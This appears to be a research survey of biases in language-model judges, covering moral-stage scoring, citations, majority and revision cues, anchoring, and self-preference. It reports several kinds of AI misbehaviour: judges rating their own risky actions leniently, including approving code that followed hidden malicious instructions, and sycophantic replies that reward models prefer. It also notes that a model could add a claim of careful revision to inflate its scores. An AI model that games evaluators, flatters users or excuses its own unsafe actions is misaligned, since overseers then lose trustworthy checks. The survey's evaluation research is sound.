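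If explanations make a judge more lenient and every reply contains one, a developer may be able to correct for this by raising the passing score. That won't work when one model explains its answers and another doesn't, because the judge will be more lenient toward the first.

Cai and colleagues didn't test moral questions. The effect could be larger there, since the judge has no image to check the argument against, but reasons can also legitimately change a moral verdict. A fair test would therefore take both good and bad advice and add a rationale that contains no new facts. "Lie to your friend, because a violent man is asking where she is" wouldn't qualify, because the reason adds a fact that matters.

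### Moral reasoning or its vocabulary

Sometimes the judge has to rate the explanation itself. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) used a language-model judge to grade moral explanations on a scale devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At stage 1, people reason about avoiding punishment. At stage 4, they appeal to rules and social order, and at stages 5 and 6 to abstract principles such as rights and human dignity.

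Kasat and colleagues put six classic dilemmas to 13 models, including whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The judge placed 86% of more than 600 replies at stages 5 and 6 of Kohlberg's scale of moral development, and 10% at stage 4. For human adults, the researchers estimate about 20% at stages 5 and 6 and 50% at stage 4. Even the lowest-scoring model averaged 5.00. The researchers suggest that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

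The high scores may partly come from the judge. No human graded the replies, and the researchers acknowledge that their judges may respond to the same language that training rewards. The three judge models they tried gave similar average scores (5.42, 5.47 and 5.35), but this doesn't show that they assigned the same stage to the same reply. The human figures come from earlier research, so the gap between models and people could partly reflect inflated scoring by the judge. Scoring real human answers with the same judge would test this.

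The study also didn't control for length. Models trained for reasoning wrote 387 words on average, compared with 241 for general chat models and 198 for coding models. The researchers checked afterwards whether models that wrote more had higher average stages and found no significant link. With only 13 models, though, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, so this check could easily miss a moderate effect of length.

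Their results for other surface features conflict. Complex sentence structure is among the strongest predictors of a high stage in one analysis but has no significant correlation with stage in another. Their main comparison for the effect of training is also inconsistent. They say that Qwen3-30B Coder, which had less training on moral language, scored lower than its general-purpose counterparts, but it averaged 5.33, above the similarly sized Qwen3-32B at 5.00.

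Kasat and colleagues also found that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices the researchers classed as low-stage. Kohlberg's stages describe a person's reasons, and people can defend either choice at most stages, so a mismatch is weak evidence of empty rhetoric unless the stated reasons argue against the choice.

The study shows that models write explanations that judges associate with the highest stages. It can't show whether the judges were grading the reasoning or the vocabulary, because nobody changed one while keeping the other fixed. Two answers to the drug dilemma could do this:

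- "He should take it. She will die without it, and anyone in her place would want the same."
- "He should take it. Universal human dignity and the social contract plainly require it."

The first gives a reason that applies to everyone, in everyday words, while the second names principles without explaining how they apply. They are about the same length, so a judge that consistently placed the second at a higher stage would probably be responding to its vocabulary.

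A judge can instead check a response for specific considerations. For *MoReBench* (2025), moral philosophy experts wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and a judge decides whether the response meets it. To test the criteria, experts wrote examples of low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning. Scores differed significantly between the quality levels, and length is unlikely to explain the difference because all the examples were about 500 words long.

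Length still affects the scores of real models, since a longer text has more chances to meet a criterion. In all five model families, a smaller model's reasoning outscored the largest model's. After the researchers adjusted for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five. The unadjusted scores favour thoroughness over concision, but they aren't necessarily biased, because a longer text may cover more considerations.

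The wording of the criteria also matters. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found that many criteria were too narrow, for example because they required two things at once. They had models rewrite 44% of the criteria in the public half of the dataset to be more general, and the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3. They conclude that the original scores underestimated the models. But with the rewritten criteria, the small Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, almost level with GPT-5.4 at 89.9. Small models may be good at this task, or models may get credit under the looser criteria for merely mentioning the right topics.

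Zhu and Lazar also had models write their own criteria, which affects how much credit hedging receives. Among the criteria that only one side thought of, 829 of the models' 5,748 (14%) were about uncertainty and the limits of one's perspective, compared with 285 of the experts' 2,542 (11%). A rubric written by a model would therefore probably reward expressions of doubt only slightly more than one written by a philosopher.

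## Citations, authority and reported approval

A reply can gain credibility from a citation or a claim of careful revision, as well as from its argument. It can also gain credibility from details in the judge's prompt, such as who wrote it, how many people liked it or what score an earlier judge gave it. A model under test can add citations and claims of revision to its own replies, but the other details usually come from whoever runs the evaluation.

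### From trust in citations to distrust

Early studies found that fake references swayed judges. *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) reported this effect in both people and language models, according to Lukassen and colleagues. CALM defined authority bias as giving a statement more credit because it cites an authority.

This preference did not appear in harm comparisons from 2025. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant put "According to Wikipedia and academic research:" in front of each reply and a link to a fake source at the end. None of the eleven judges' win rates rose, and seven fell by 3 to 8 points, even though safe replies about misinformation often cite sources. On near-identical pairs, the net preference for the cited copy ranged from +2 to −48 points. Command R penalised citations most in both tests. It penalised the apology by almost the same amounts, so it may penalise any odd opening rather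 than citations in particular.

Lukassen and colleagues also included two older judges in the citation test described earlier. GPT-4-Turbo had invented a book, a web address and a quotation from a famous person to support each answer. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each judge chose the answer with the citation.

| Judge | Citation on the worse answer | Citation on the better answer |
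|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +12 | +6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | −13 | −14 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −36 | −32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −19 | −36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −14 | −39 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −22 | −38 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −22 | −36 |

Only GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with citations. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o already penalized them, and the 2026 judges penalized them much more. When the better answer had the citation, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62% to 48%, a net loss of about a quarter of its correct verdicts. The net loss for the 2026 judges was just over half.

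Casu and colleagues found the same aversion in six other judges in November 2026. When a fabricated citation changed a verdict, the verdict moved against the cited answer 89% of the time. However, they used CALM's released file, and Lukassen and colleagues discovered that most citations in it belong to other questions. A judge would be right to mark down an answer about Python code that cites a book on birds. But this mix-up can't explain the aversion in general. Lukassen and colleagues wrote new citations that matched the answers, and their figures imply that nearly every changed verdict among the 2026 judges still moved away from the citation.

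### Why judges might penalise a citation

Newer judges may recognise that the sources are fake, but plausible citations did about as much damage as obvious inventions, such as a quotation in which Nelson Mandela confirms the last step in a puzzle about a young bird leaving its nest. When the better answer had the citation, the median 2026 judge changed 41% of its verdicts for quotations, 40% for books and 31% for web addresses. The typed decision models also penalised citations, and two of them have only about 4 billion parameters. Models that small are unlikely to know which books exist, so they are probably reacting to how the citation looks or to how little it adds.

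Differences between the tests explain only some of the conflicting results, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2026 judges reacted in opposite ways to the same prompts. The grading format may also matter. When Xu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B score answers one at a time, adding a plausible academic reference changed the average score by only 0.02 points out of 10.

A judge may also be right to penalise an invented source, since CALM instructs it to consider accuracy. In a harm comparison, a fake source may make the chemtrail tweets worse, but it hardly makes a refusal less safe. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant do not identify the cause, and their results combine both situations.

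Testing real citations would help separate these explanations. A tester could make three copies of an answer and add a real, relevant source to the first, a real but irrelevant source to the second and an invented source to the third. A judge that detects fabrication should penalise only the third copy, while one that marks down the citation format itself would penalise all three. The difference matters for safety because a good reply about self-harm or medication may cite official guidance, and a judge that penalises real citations could favour a worse reply with no sources.

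### Favourable and unfavourable notes

Xu and colleagues mainly studied what happens inside a judge, but they also ran a broad behavioural test. They took 500 questions from each of nine benchmarks, with answers from a pool of six models. For each of seven cues, they made a favourable and an unfavourable version of each answer. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10 under a strict prompt that reserved scores of 7 and above for exceptional answers.

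The table shows the average changes for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave the original answers 5.84. The descriptions are based on the researchers' examples.

| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion | 96% of reviewers rated it highly | −0.46 | Only 19% did | −1.56 |
| Author | An LGBTQ+ advocate | −0.19 | A known extremist | −0.94 |
| Citation | An academic reference | +0.02 | "Citation needed" tags and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
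| Length | Slightly longer | +0.16 | Shorter | −0.60 |
| Revision | Carefully revised | +0.77 | Raw AI output that no human reviewed | −0.57 |
| Source model | GPT-4 | +0.01 | GPT-2 | −0.38 |
| Tone | Scholarly | +0.17 | Scornful | −0.07 |

All seven judges reacted more to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. Unfavourable cues lowered scores by an average of 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) to 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised them by an average of only 0.02 to 0.24 points, and those averages exclude the majority opinion and author cues, whose favourable versions lowered Llama's scores. The strict prompt kept the average score near 5.5, so a lack of room at the top of the scale doesn't explain the imbalance. The researchers compare it to negativity bias, the human tendency to give bad information more weight than good.

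Another possibility is that judges dislike some added notes whatever their content. Suppose a note about reviewers always costs *n* points, approval adds *v* points and disapproval subtracts *v* points. The results for majority opinion then give

−*n* + *v* = −0.46

−*n* − *v* = −1.56

so *n* = 1.01 and *v* = 0.55. A judge that gave approval and disapproval exactly equal weight, but took off a point for the note itself, would therefore produce the same scores. A neutral note, such as one giving the number of reviewers but not their opinions, would separate the two explanations, but the study didn't include one. The cost can't be the same for every kind of note, because the claim of careful revision was also an added note and it raised the score.

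The favourable and unfavourable versions of the cues weren't equally strong. "A known extremist" is much more negative than "an LGBTQ+ advocate" is positive. The unfavourable citation cue also marks several claims as unsupported, while the favourable one adds a single reference.

Xu and colleagues checked whether people would react the same way. For each of the majority, citation, author and revision cues, three raters compared 250 answers with their altered versions. The average quality ratings stayed within 0.04 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the raters could see that both versions contained the same answer, while the judge saw only one version. The printed prompts also don't include the question. If the judge really had no question to work from, other reviewers' opinions would be reasonable evidence of quality.

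Only the claim of careful revision clearly inflated scores. It raised Llama's average score on all nine benchmarks, with increases ranging from 0.41 points on school maths problems to 1.15 on graduate-level science questions. A model could easily add this claim to every reply to get higher scores.

Stronger judges may be harder to fool. The five favourable cues averaged for GPT-4.1 raised the scores it gave by a mean of 0.02 points, or 0.10 in total. If the revision claim had added 0.77 points, as it did for Llama, the other four cues would together have had to subtract 0.67.

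Most of the nine benchmarks test factual knowledge or reasoning, so nobody knows whether these results apply to harm ratings. It is also unclear which way some cues would push those ratings. A note that most reviewers found a reply unhelpful suggests that the reply is less useful, but an unhelpful reply to someone building a weapon is safer. On the stereotype test BBQ, majority disapproval lowered scores by 1.75 points and the extremist label lowered them by 2.03, so these cues can have large effects on socially sensitive material. The closest evidence on harm is Llama Guard 4's response to the unsupported course preface in *Style Over Substance*.

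### Majorities and famous names in newer judges

Recent judges seem to resist majority opinion fairly well when they compare two answers. Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Beyond the changes expected by chance, this changed 15 in 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts, but only 3 in 100 of GPT-4o's and between 1 and 6 in 100 for the judges from 2026. None of the 2026 judges met the researchers' standard for bias. Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed one such claim, writing "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy," even though the instructions hadn't warned the judges about majorities.

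Famous model names had similarly little effect. The researchers labelled the worse answer with the name of a strong current model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and the better answer with that of an older one, such as Llama-2-7B. The labels changed 10 in 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond chance, and between 1 and 6 in 100 for the 2026 judges. This time the prompt told the judges not to favour particular names. Some labels also named a model from the judge's own family, which could have a separate effect.

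This resistance can disappear when a developer turns the same model into a different kind of judge. Perplexity Decider and Clef are typed decision models built on Qwen3.8-27B. The majority claim changed 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B, but 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef. The experiment can't show whether the extra training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation caused the difference. Developers often build guard and reward models by retraining a general model too, so these may not keep the original's resistance.

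### Earlier scores and labels

A judge's prompt sometimes includes a previous verdict on the same text, for example when a system asks a model to revise its work until it passes. The previous score might influence the new one through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. In the classic experiment, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then guessed the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. They guessed 25% after the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% after it stopped at 65.

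In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight judges score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and answers to factual questions. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a supposedly genuine earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4.

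Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when given this information. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but less than 0.1 for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B. The share of passing grades fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1.

This effect may be only partly anchoring, in which a judge's score moves towards an earlier one. If it were anchoring, an earlier score of 1.0 should lower the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9. The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and found that the size of the earlier score hardly mattered for a piece of creative writing. For a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27 points. GPT-4.1 may therefore be reacting partly to the number and partly to being told that the text had already failed. Every earlier score was a failing one, so the experiment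 can't show whether a high score would raise the new one.

The researchers also ran a test closer to harm rating, using 441 messages from a system that checks whether messaging campaigns follow the rules. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. When GPT-4.1 rechecked those 222 without seeing the classifier's label, it corrected 21.6% of the errors, but it corrected only 11.3% when the prompt included that label. Mentioning a revision without giving the label did not lower the correction rate (23.0%).

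Kapetanovic and colleagues put a wrong label in the prompt for each of the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and 17 of its 167 correct verdicts changed to the wrong label. All of these messages were drifting or prohibited, so a change to "compliant" would have let a violation through. The researchers don't report how many of the 17 verdicts changed to "compliant".

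Some deference to an earlier label can be sensible if the first classifier is usually right, but the one in this test was right only half the time. When a second review is meant to catch the first classifier's mistakes, the reviewer is more likely to miss them if shown the original label.

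## Resemblance to the judge's own writing

Judges often score their own model's replies higher than other models' replies. At least four explanations fit that result. The judge may write better replies. It may recognise its own text and favour it. It may favour any text that it finds predictable, which would include most of what it writes. Or it may favour text labelled as its own, whoever wrote it. If the judge's replies are better, its preference is correct, so only a preference beyond what quality warrants counts as self-preference.

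| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better writing | Compare the verdicts with known right answers | The judge favours its own reply only when it is better |
| Recognition | Train the judge to be better at spotting its own text | Its preference for that text grows too |
| Predictability | Use replies that the judge didn't write | It still favours the ones it finds predictable |
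| Label | Put different author labels on one text | The score follows the label |

### The early experiments

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng ran the founding experiment on self-recognition in 2024, using summaries of news articles. They found that models could recognise their own summaries and favoured them, and that models that were better at recognising their summaries favoured them more strongly. Fine-tuning strengthened both the recognition and the preference, according to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), which summarises the study. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, although fine-tuning could have changed the judges in other ways.

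Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran the summary experiment with a control. They used cases where the judge's own summary was worse than a competitor's, according to GPT-5. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave their own summary a 47 to 50% chance of being better, which looks like self-preference. The researchers then replaced the judge's summary with another model's summary that had also lost to the competitor. The judges rated that summary's chances 18 to 23 percentage points higher than their own summary's. The substitutes may have been better summaries, since they only had to lose to the same competitor. Even so, the result gives no sign that these judges favoured their own bad summaries.

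The predictability explanation comes from Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

When used as a judge, GPT-4 showed a significant preference for its own text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a model, and is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of one in four. More generally, judges rated low-perplexity text higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written it. Wataoka and Takahashi concluded that judges favour their own text because it is familiar.

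This evidence is correlational, and predictable text may also be more polished or conventional. A stricter test would measure how much of the preference remains after accounting for predictability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) sets up such a test for model families by recording the probability each judge assigns to every reply.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

Questions with known answers can show whether a judge is right to prefer its own reply. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used maths, general knowledge and programming questions. (This is a different Chen from the one who wrote the apology study.) Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others, and the researchers looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

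When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model's answer is rarely the wrong one. For example, if a judge always chooses its own answer, and that answer is the right one in 95 of 100 pairs, it chooses correctly 95% of the time even though it gets all of the other five pairs wrong.

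The 86% doesn't prove self-preference, though. A judge that can't solve a problem may fail to spot a wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg and colleagues' control addresses this:

excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On average, the control removed 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reruns of earlier experiments, but the results varied widely between judges. On general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%, and 19 points of that remained after the control. Llama-3.2-3B had an excess of −13 points, so it was more likely to pick other models' wrong answers than its own. The average counts cases like Llama's as reductions of more than 100%. The larger models tended to keep more of their preference, although the figure for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 50 questions.

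When there is no answer key, researchers can keep the reply the same and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors, then rank all eight answers with the authors' names hidden. For each answer, they calculated

rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote it

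A positive number means that a judge ranked its own answer closer to first place than the other judges did. All eight judges favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest bias, at 2.94 places. Its win rates imply that it ranked its own answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at about 4.7.

Claude Opus 5 had a bias of only 0.97 places, but its bias could hardly have been larger. The other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0, and it put them first almost every time. The measure can therefore understate bias in models whose answers other judges already rank near the top.

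This method controls for the quality of the answer, but not for differences in the judges' standards. A model that favours thoroughness will probably write thorough answers and rank them highly, even without recognising them as its own. Its standards could also be better than the other judges'. The researchers had not completed their blinded review by physicians, so the results don't show which rankings best matched clinical quality.

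Some judges rate their own replies lower than other judges do. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges on 500 general prompts. GPT-4o gave its own replies a win rate 38% lower than the average the other judges gave them, while GLM-4-Flash gave its own a win rate 90% higher, so a developer can't assume that every judge needs the same correction.

### The same text under different names

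Changing only the author label leaves the text the same, so quality, recognition and predictability can't explain a difference in scores. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked three judges to score the writing quality of four documents, which Popov had written without AI, from 0 to 10. The filename included no author, a person (Sergey or Chen) or a model (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, for 10,944 scores.

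In a second study, models from the judges' three families wrote 90 texts, and the judges scored each one 12 times under each of eight filenames. Popov used the scores judges gave to other families' texts to estimate how generous each judge was and how well each family wrote. Any points a judge gave its own family's text beyond what these estimates predicted counted as self-preference. The table shows both studies' results in points out of 10. The label columns compare scores under the judge's own family name with scores under the names of the other two families.

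| Judge | Own label on human text | Own family's text, no author named | Own label on own family's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.04 | +0.34 | +0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.10 | −0.28 | +0.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.05 | +0.55 | +0.16 |

GPT and Gemini favoured their own family's text, while Claude marked its own down. Labelling text as their own family's mattered much less. The effect of the text itself could come from recognition, predictability or shared standards, and this experiment can't separate them.

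The effects on some documents are much larger than the averages. On the four human-written texts, Claude's own label changed its score by −0.56, −0.49, −0.09 and +0.75 compared with the rival labels. These nearly cancel, giving an average of −0.10. Each figure averages hundreds of scores, so the differences aren't just random variation.

Popov therefore divided the label effects into a persistent part, which is the same for every document, and a part that depends on the document. If *P* is the standard deviation of the persistent effects and *D* that of the document-specific effects, then

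persistent share = *P*² / (*P*² + *D*²)

For Claude, *P* was 0.11 and *D* was 0.22 on the human-written texts, so about a fifth of the variation was persistent. On the model-written texts, after correction for random variation between repeats, the persistent share was 18% for Claude and 63 to 64% for the other two. Subtracting a fixed number of points for each label would therefore leave most of Claude's label bias in place.

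The filename's effect may also depend on how the judge receives it. Popov put it in the prompt text. In a small follow-up with one document, a "Claude" label raised the score Claude gave by 0.69 points when the label was in the prompt, but lowered it by 0.28 points when Claude opened the document as an uploaded file.

Labels that say "your own" have a clearer effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score one another's selections from 1 to 7. The elements were prewritten sentences, so the models' writing styles could not affect the scores. A selection scored 0.43 points higher with the label "your own selection" than with "another language model". The increase was about the same whether or not the label was true.

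Without labels, the judges showed no overall self-preference once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This result excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same two scores. The selections did contain clues to which model had made them, since a simple program could identify the model 51% of the time, against 10% by chance. Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, but it is a fairly weak test of predictability because the judges had not written any of the sentences.

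In 85 matched pairs of research proposals, labeling a proposal "your own" also raised its overall score by 0.20 points out of 10. But the label lowered the feasibility score by 0.12, so a judge that favors its own work overall may still score it more harshly on a particular criterion.

In the medical study, by contrast, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the real name of the model that had written each answer. Most of the bias therefore doesn't depend on seeing a name, and hiding names won't remove it.

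Researchers can also test the label's effect by changing the identity a judge is given. In experiments reported in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), researchers told GPT-4o and Gemini-2.0-Flash either their real identity or the other model's. The models then rated job candidates or software associated with one of the two, and some of the tests asked for safety ratings. In 20 of 24 tests, the models favoured whichever option matched the identity they had been given. Because the preference followed the assigned identity, recognition of familiar text can't explain it.

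### Leniency towards the judge's own unsafe replies

Most of the evidence so far comes from general quality ratings. There is less evidence on harm, and it is less consistent. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, analysed 7,489 verdicts and found that judges were less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from their own model family, after accounting for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. The effect was modest and didn't substantially change the comparison between models.

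*DistressBench* (2026), which rates support for people in crisis, found no material self-preference. Three judges scored 25 models. After similar adjustments, their scores for models from their own family differed from the expected scores by at most 0.012, within the ordinary scatter of 0.016. Llama 4 Maverick scored every model leniently, which had made it seem to favour itself, but it ranked its own replies last.

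*MHSafeEval* (2026) also reports no sign that judges treat their own model family differently when assessing simulated counsellors, but its test is weak. GPT-4o-mini and a Gemini judge agreed on 60% of replies from GPT-3.5 and 62% of those from Gemini 2.5. Agreement rates don't show which judge was more lenient, so each could have favoured its own family.

*aipsy-judge*, by Keeman and Keeman (2026), most clearly shows the need to adjust for leniency. Three models wrote and graded 3,000 mental-health, companionship and coaching messages for psychological safety, from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored its own messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored their own 0.12 points lower. Keeman and Keeman conclude that only Gemini favoured itself.

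But Gemini was also the most lenient judge overall, and Claude was the strictest. Each model wrote a third of the messages, so the published averages imply how each judge treated the other models' messages:

| Judge | Gap from other judges on its own messages | Gap on other models' messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
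| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

By this measure, Claude treated its own messages more favourably than Gemini did, relative to its usual strictness. But the figures are only a rough guide. Claude gave Gemini's messages 2.68 on average, so its result may reflect a low, possibly justified, opinion of Gemini's gentle style. Gemini's scores for the other models averaged about 4.77, so it had little room to score them higher.

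The strongest evidence on harm comes from judges that assess an action in the same conversation where they took it. A chat model's input is divided into user turns and assistant turns, and the assistant is the model itself. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate an action both when the user presented it in a fresh conversation and when it was part of an assistant turn. The action was identical in both cases, so its quality and style can't explain any difference in the ratings.

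Models often rated an action as less risky when it appeared in their own turn of the conversation. In one setting, this made a judge five times as likely to approve a code change that followed malicious instructions hidden in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 in its own turn. Simply telling the judge who had written the code typically changed average ratings by less than half a point.

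The bias was strongest when the judge had produced the action itself, and it often vanished when another model's action was put in the same position. A developer who tests a judge only on prewritten examples could therefore miss it. Presenting the action in a fresh conversation largely avoids the bias.

Khullar and colleagues found less consistent results on ethics. When models wrote stories about moral dilemmas from an online forum and then rated the stories' harmfulness, the leniency tended to be greatest for their own stories. When ethical essays they had not written appeared in their own turn, the models' ratings more often became lenient than strict, but seven of the ten models became stricter on average. Gemma 3 27B became stricter by 2.42 points out of 10, while Claude 3.5 Haiku became more lenient by 0.74.

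Researchers could adapt Roytburg and colleagues' control to test directly whether judges are lenient towards their own unsafe replies. For each dangerous request, they would take two replies that people had rated equally harmful, one from the judge and one from another model. They would then compare how often the judge called each one safe in a fresh conversation. None of these harm studies includes that comparison, so the leniency in *CAREBench* could still come from differences in the replies or in the judges' standards.

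### Test material written by a judge

Self-preference can also interfere with tests of other cues. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's length test, Command R judged replies that it had lengthened itself. It preferred the longer version by 8 points on near-identical pairs, which could be a preference for its own wording instead of length. The confound is probably small, because Llama 3 70B had the same 8-point preference and Command R Plus had none. They also note that some judges compared replies from their own model family with those from another, as when GPT-4o judged replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

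Every judge in their apology test saw the same wording, which may have resembled some judges' own refusals more than others'. If so, part of the preference for the apology could be a preference for familiar wording. To find out, a tester could collect refusals of the same request from several models and have people select ones that are equally honest, clear and considerate. Each judge would then rate the ethical quality of every refusal. If a judge favours its own, the tester could have an unrelated model paraphrase all the refusals and check whether the preference disappears.

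## Finding out whether a bias comes from human raters

A judge that reacts to a surface cue may have learned the reaction from people, because developers usually train chat models and reward models on human ratings. If human raters don't react to the cue, developers can use their labels to correct the judge. If they do, more labels from similar raters will reinforce the bias, and comparing the judge with those raters won't reveal it.

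### Comparing people with the judge

The test has four steps:

1. Give people the same counterfactual pairs as the judge, with the same rubric and the same options. If the judge can't call a tie, people shouldn't be able to either.
2. Measure how much the cue changes verdicts in each group, and in which direction.
3. Test the judge's underlying model before and after preference training, the stage in which it learns from comparisons of replies.
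4. Count how often the cue accompanies the preferred reply in the training data.

The first two steps lead to one of four outcomes. The effects in this table are net win rates (wins minus losses) for the version with the cue, and the numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Pattern | Effect in people | Effect in the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Same direction, similar size | +20 | +22 |
| Amplified | Same direction, larger in the judge | +10 | +60 |
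| Absent in humans | Clear only in the judge | 0 | +40 |
| Reversed | Opposite directions | −15 | +30 |

A judge may also react in the same direction as people but less strongly. "Absent in humans" is the hardest outcome to establish, because a small study can miss a small effect. If people split evenly on 100 pairs, the 95% interval for their true preference still runs from about 40% to 60%.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, carried out every step except the third. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). A language model rewrote each reply to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions had the rewriter's style. For each feature, three people compared each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided which version was preferred. Four reward models and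 three prompted judges (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet) compared the same pairs.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The prompted judges chose the sycophantic reply about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Some of that gap may arise because people could call a tie, which the study counted as not choosing the sycophantic reply, while the models had to pick one.

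The reward models chose sycophantic replies about as often as people did, which looks like a shared bias. Yet they disagreed with people on roughly 40% of those pairs. If people choose the reply with the cue in a share *p* of pairs and the model does so in a share *q*, and their choices are unrelated, they will disagree on

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)

of the pairs. With both shares at 50%, that is 50%, so 40% is only slightly better than chance. Similar averages therefore don't show that a judge and its raters like the same replies, and a tester should report agreement on individual pairs too.

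### Biases that people share

People do give credit for confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound authoritative or cautious. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality and another marked errors. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as a stand-in for experts.

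Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was assertive. They also reported more errors in cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious texts. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but this doesn't show which caused which, since good answers may also sound more assertive.

In the EMBER test, by contrast, expressions of doubt hardly affected people's accuracy, perhaps because they had a reference answer and so less reason to rely on tone. Whether people share a model's bias may therefore depend on how easily they can check the content. Moral advice has no reference answer, so it is more like the texts that misled the crowdworkers.

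People also sometimes prefer being agreed with to being corrected. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) compared replies that endorsed 266 misconceptions with replies that corrected them. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the endorsement to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still chose the endorsement 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably on harder misconceptions. Each endorsement was the best of 4,096 attempts, so ordinary flattery would probably be less persuasive.

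### Human ratings of machine moral advice

People sometimes prefer machine-written moral advice to human advice, so a language-model judge with the same preference isn't necessarily favouring text because a machine wrote it. In Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), *The Moral Turing Test*, 30 people and two OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family answered 60 scenarios with a yes or no and a justification. Another 230 people then said whether they agreed with each answer and whether they thought a person or a machine had written it.

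Raters agreed more with the machines on personal moral dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others, and more with people on everyday choices, such as whether to wait for a sale before buying a computer. Agreement didn't clearly differ on less personal dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar. Length and typing errors didn't predict agreement, and the pattern remained when the researchers shortened the machine answers and added typos.

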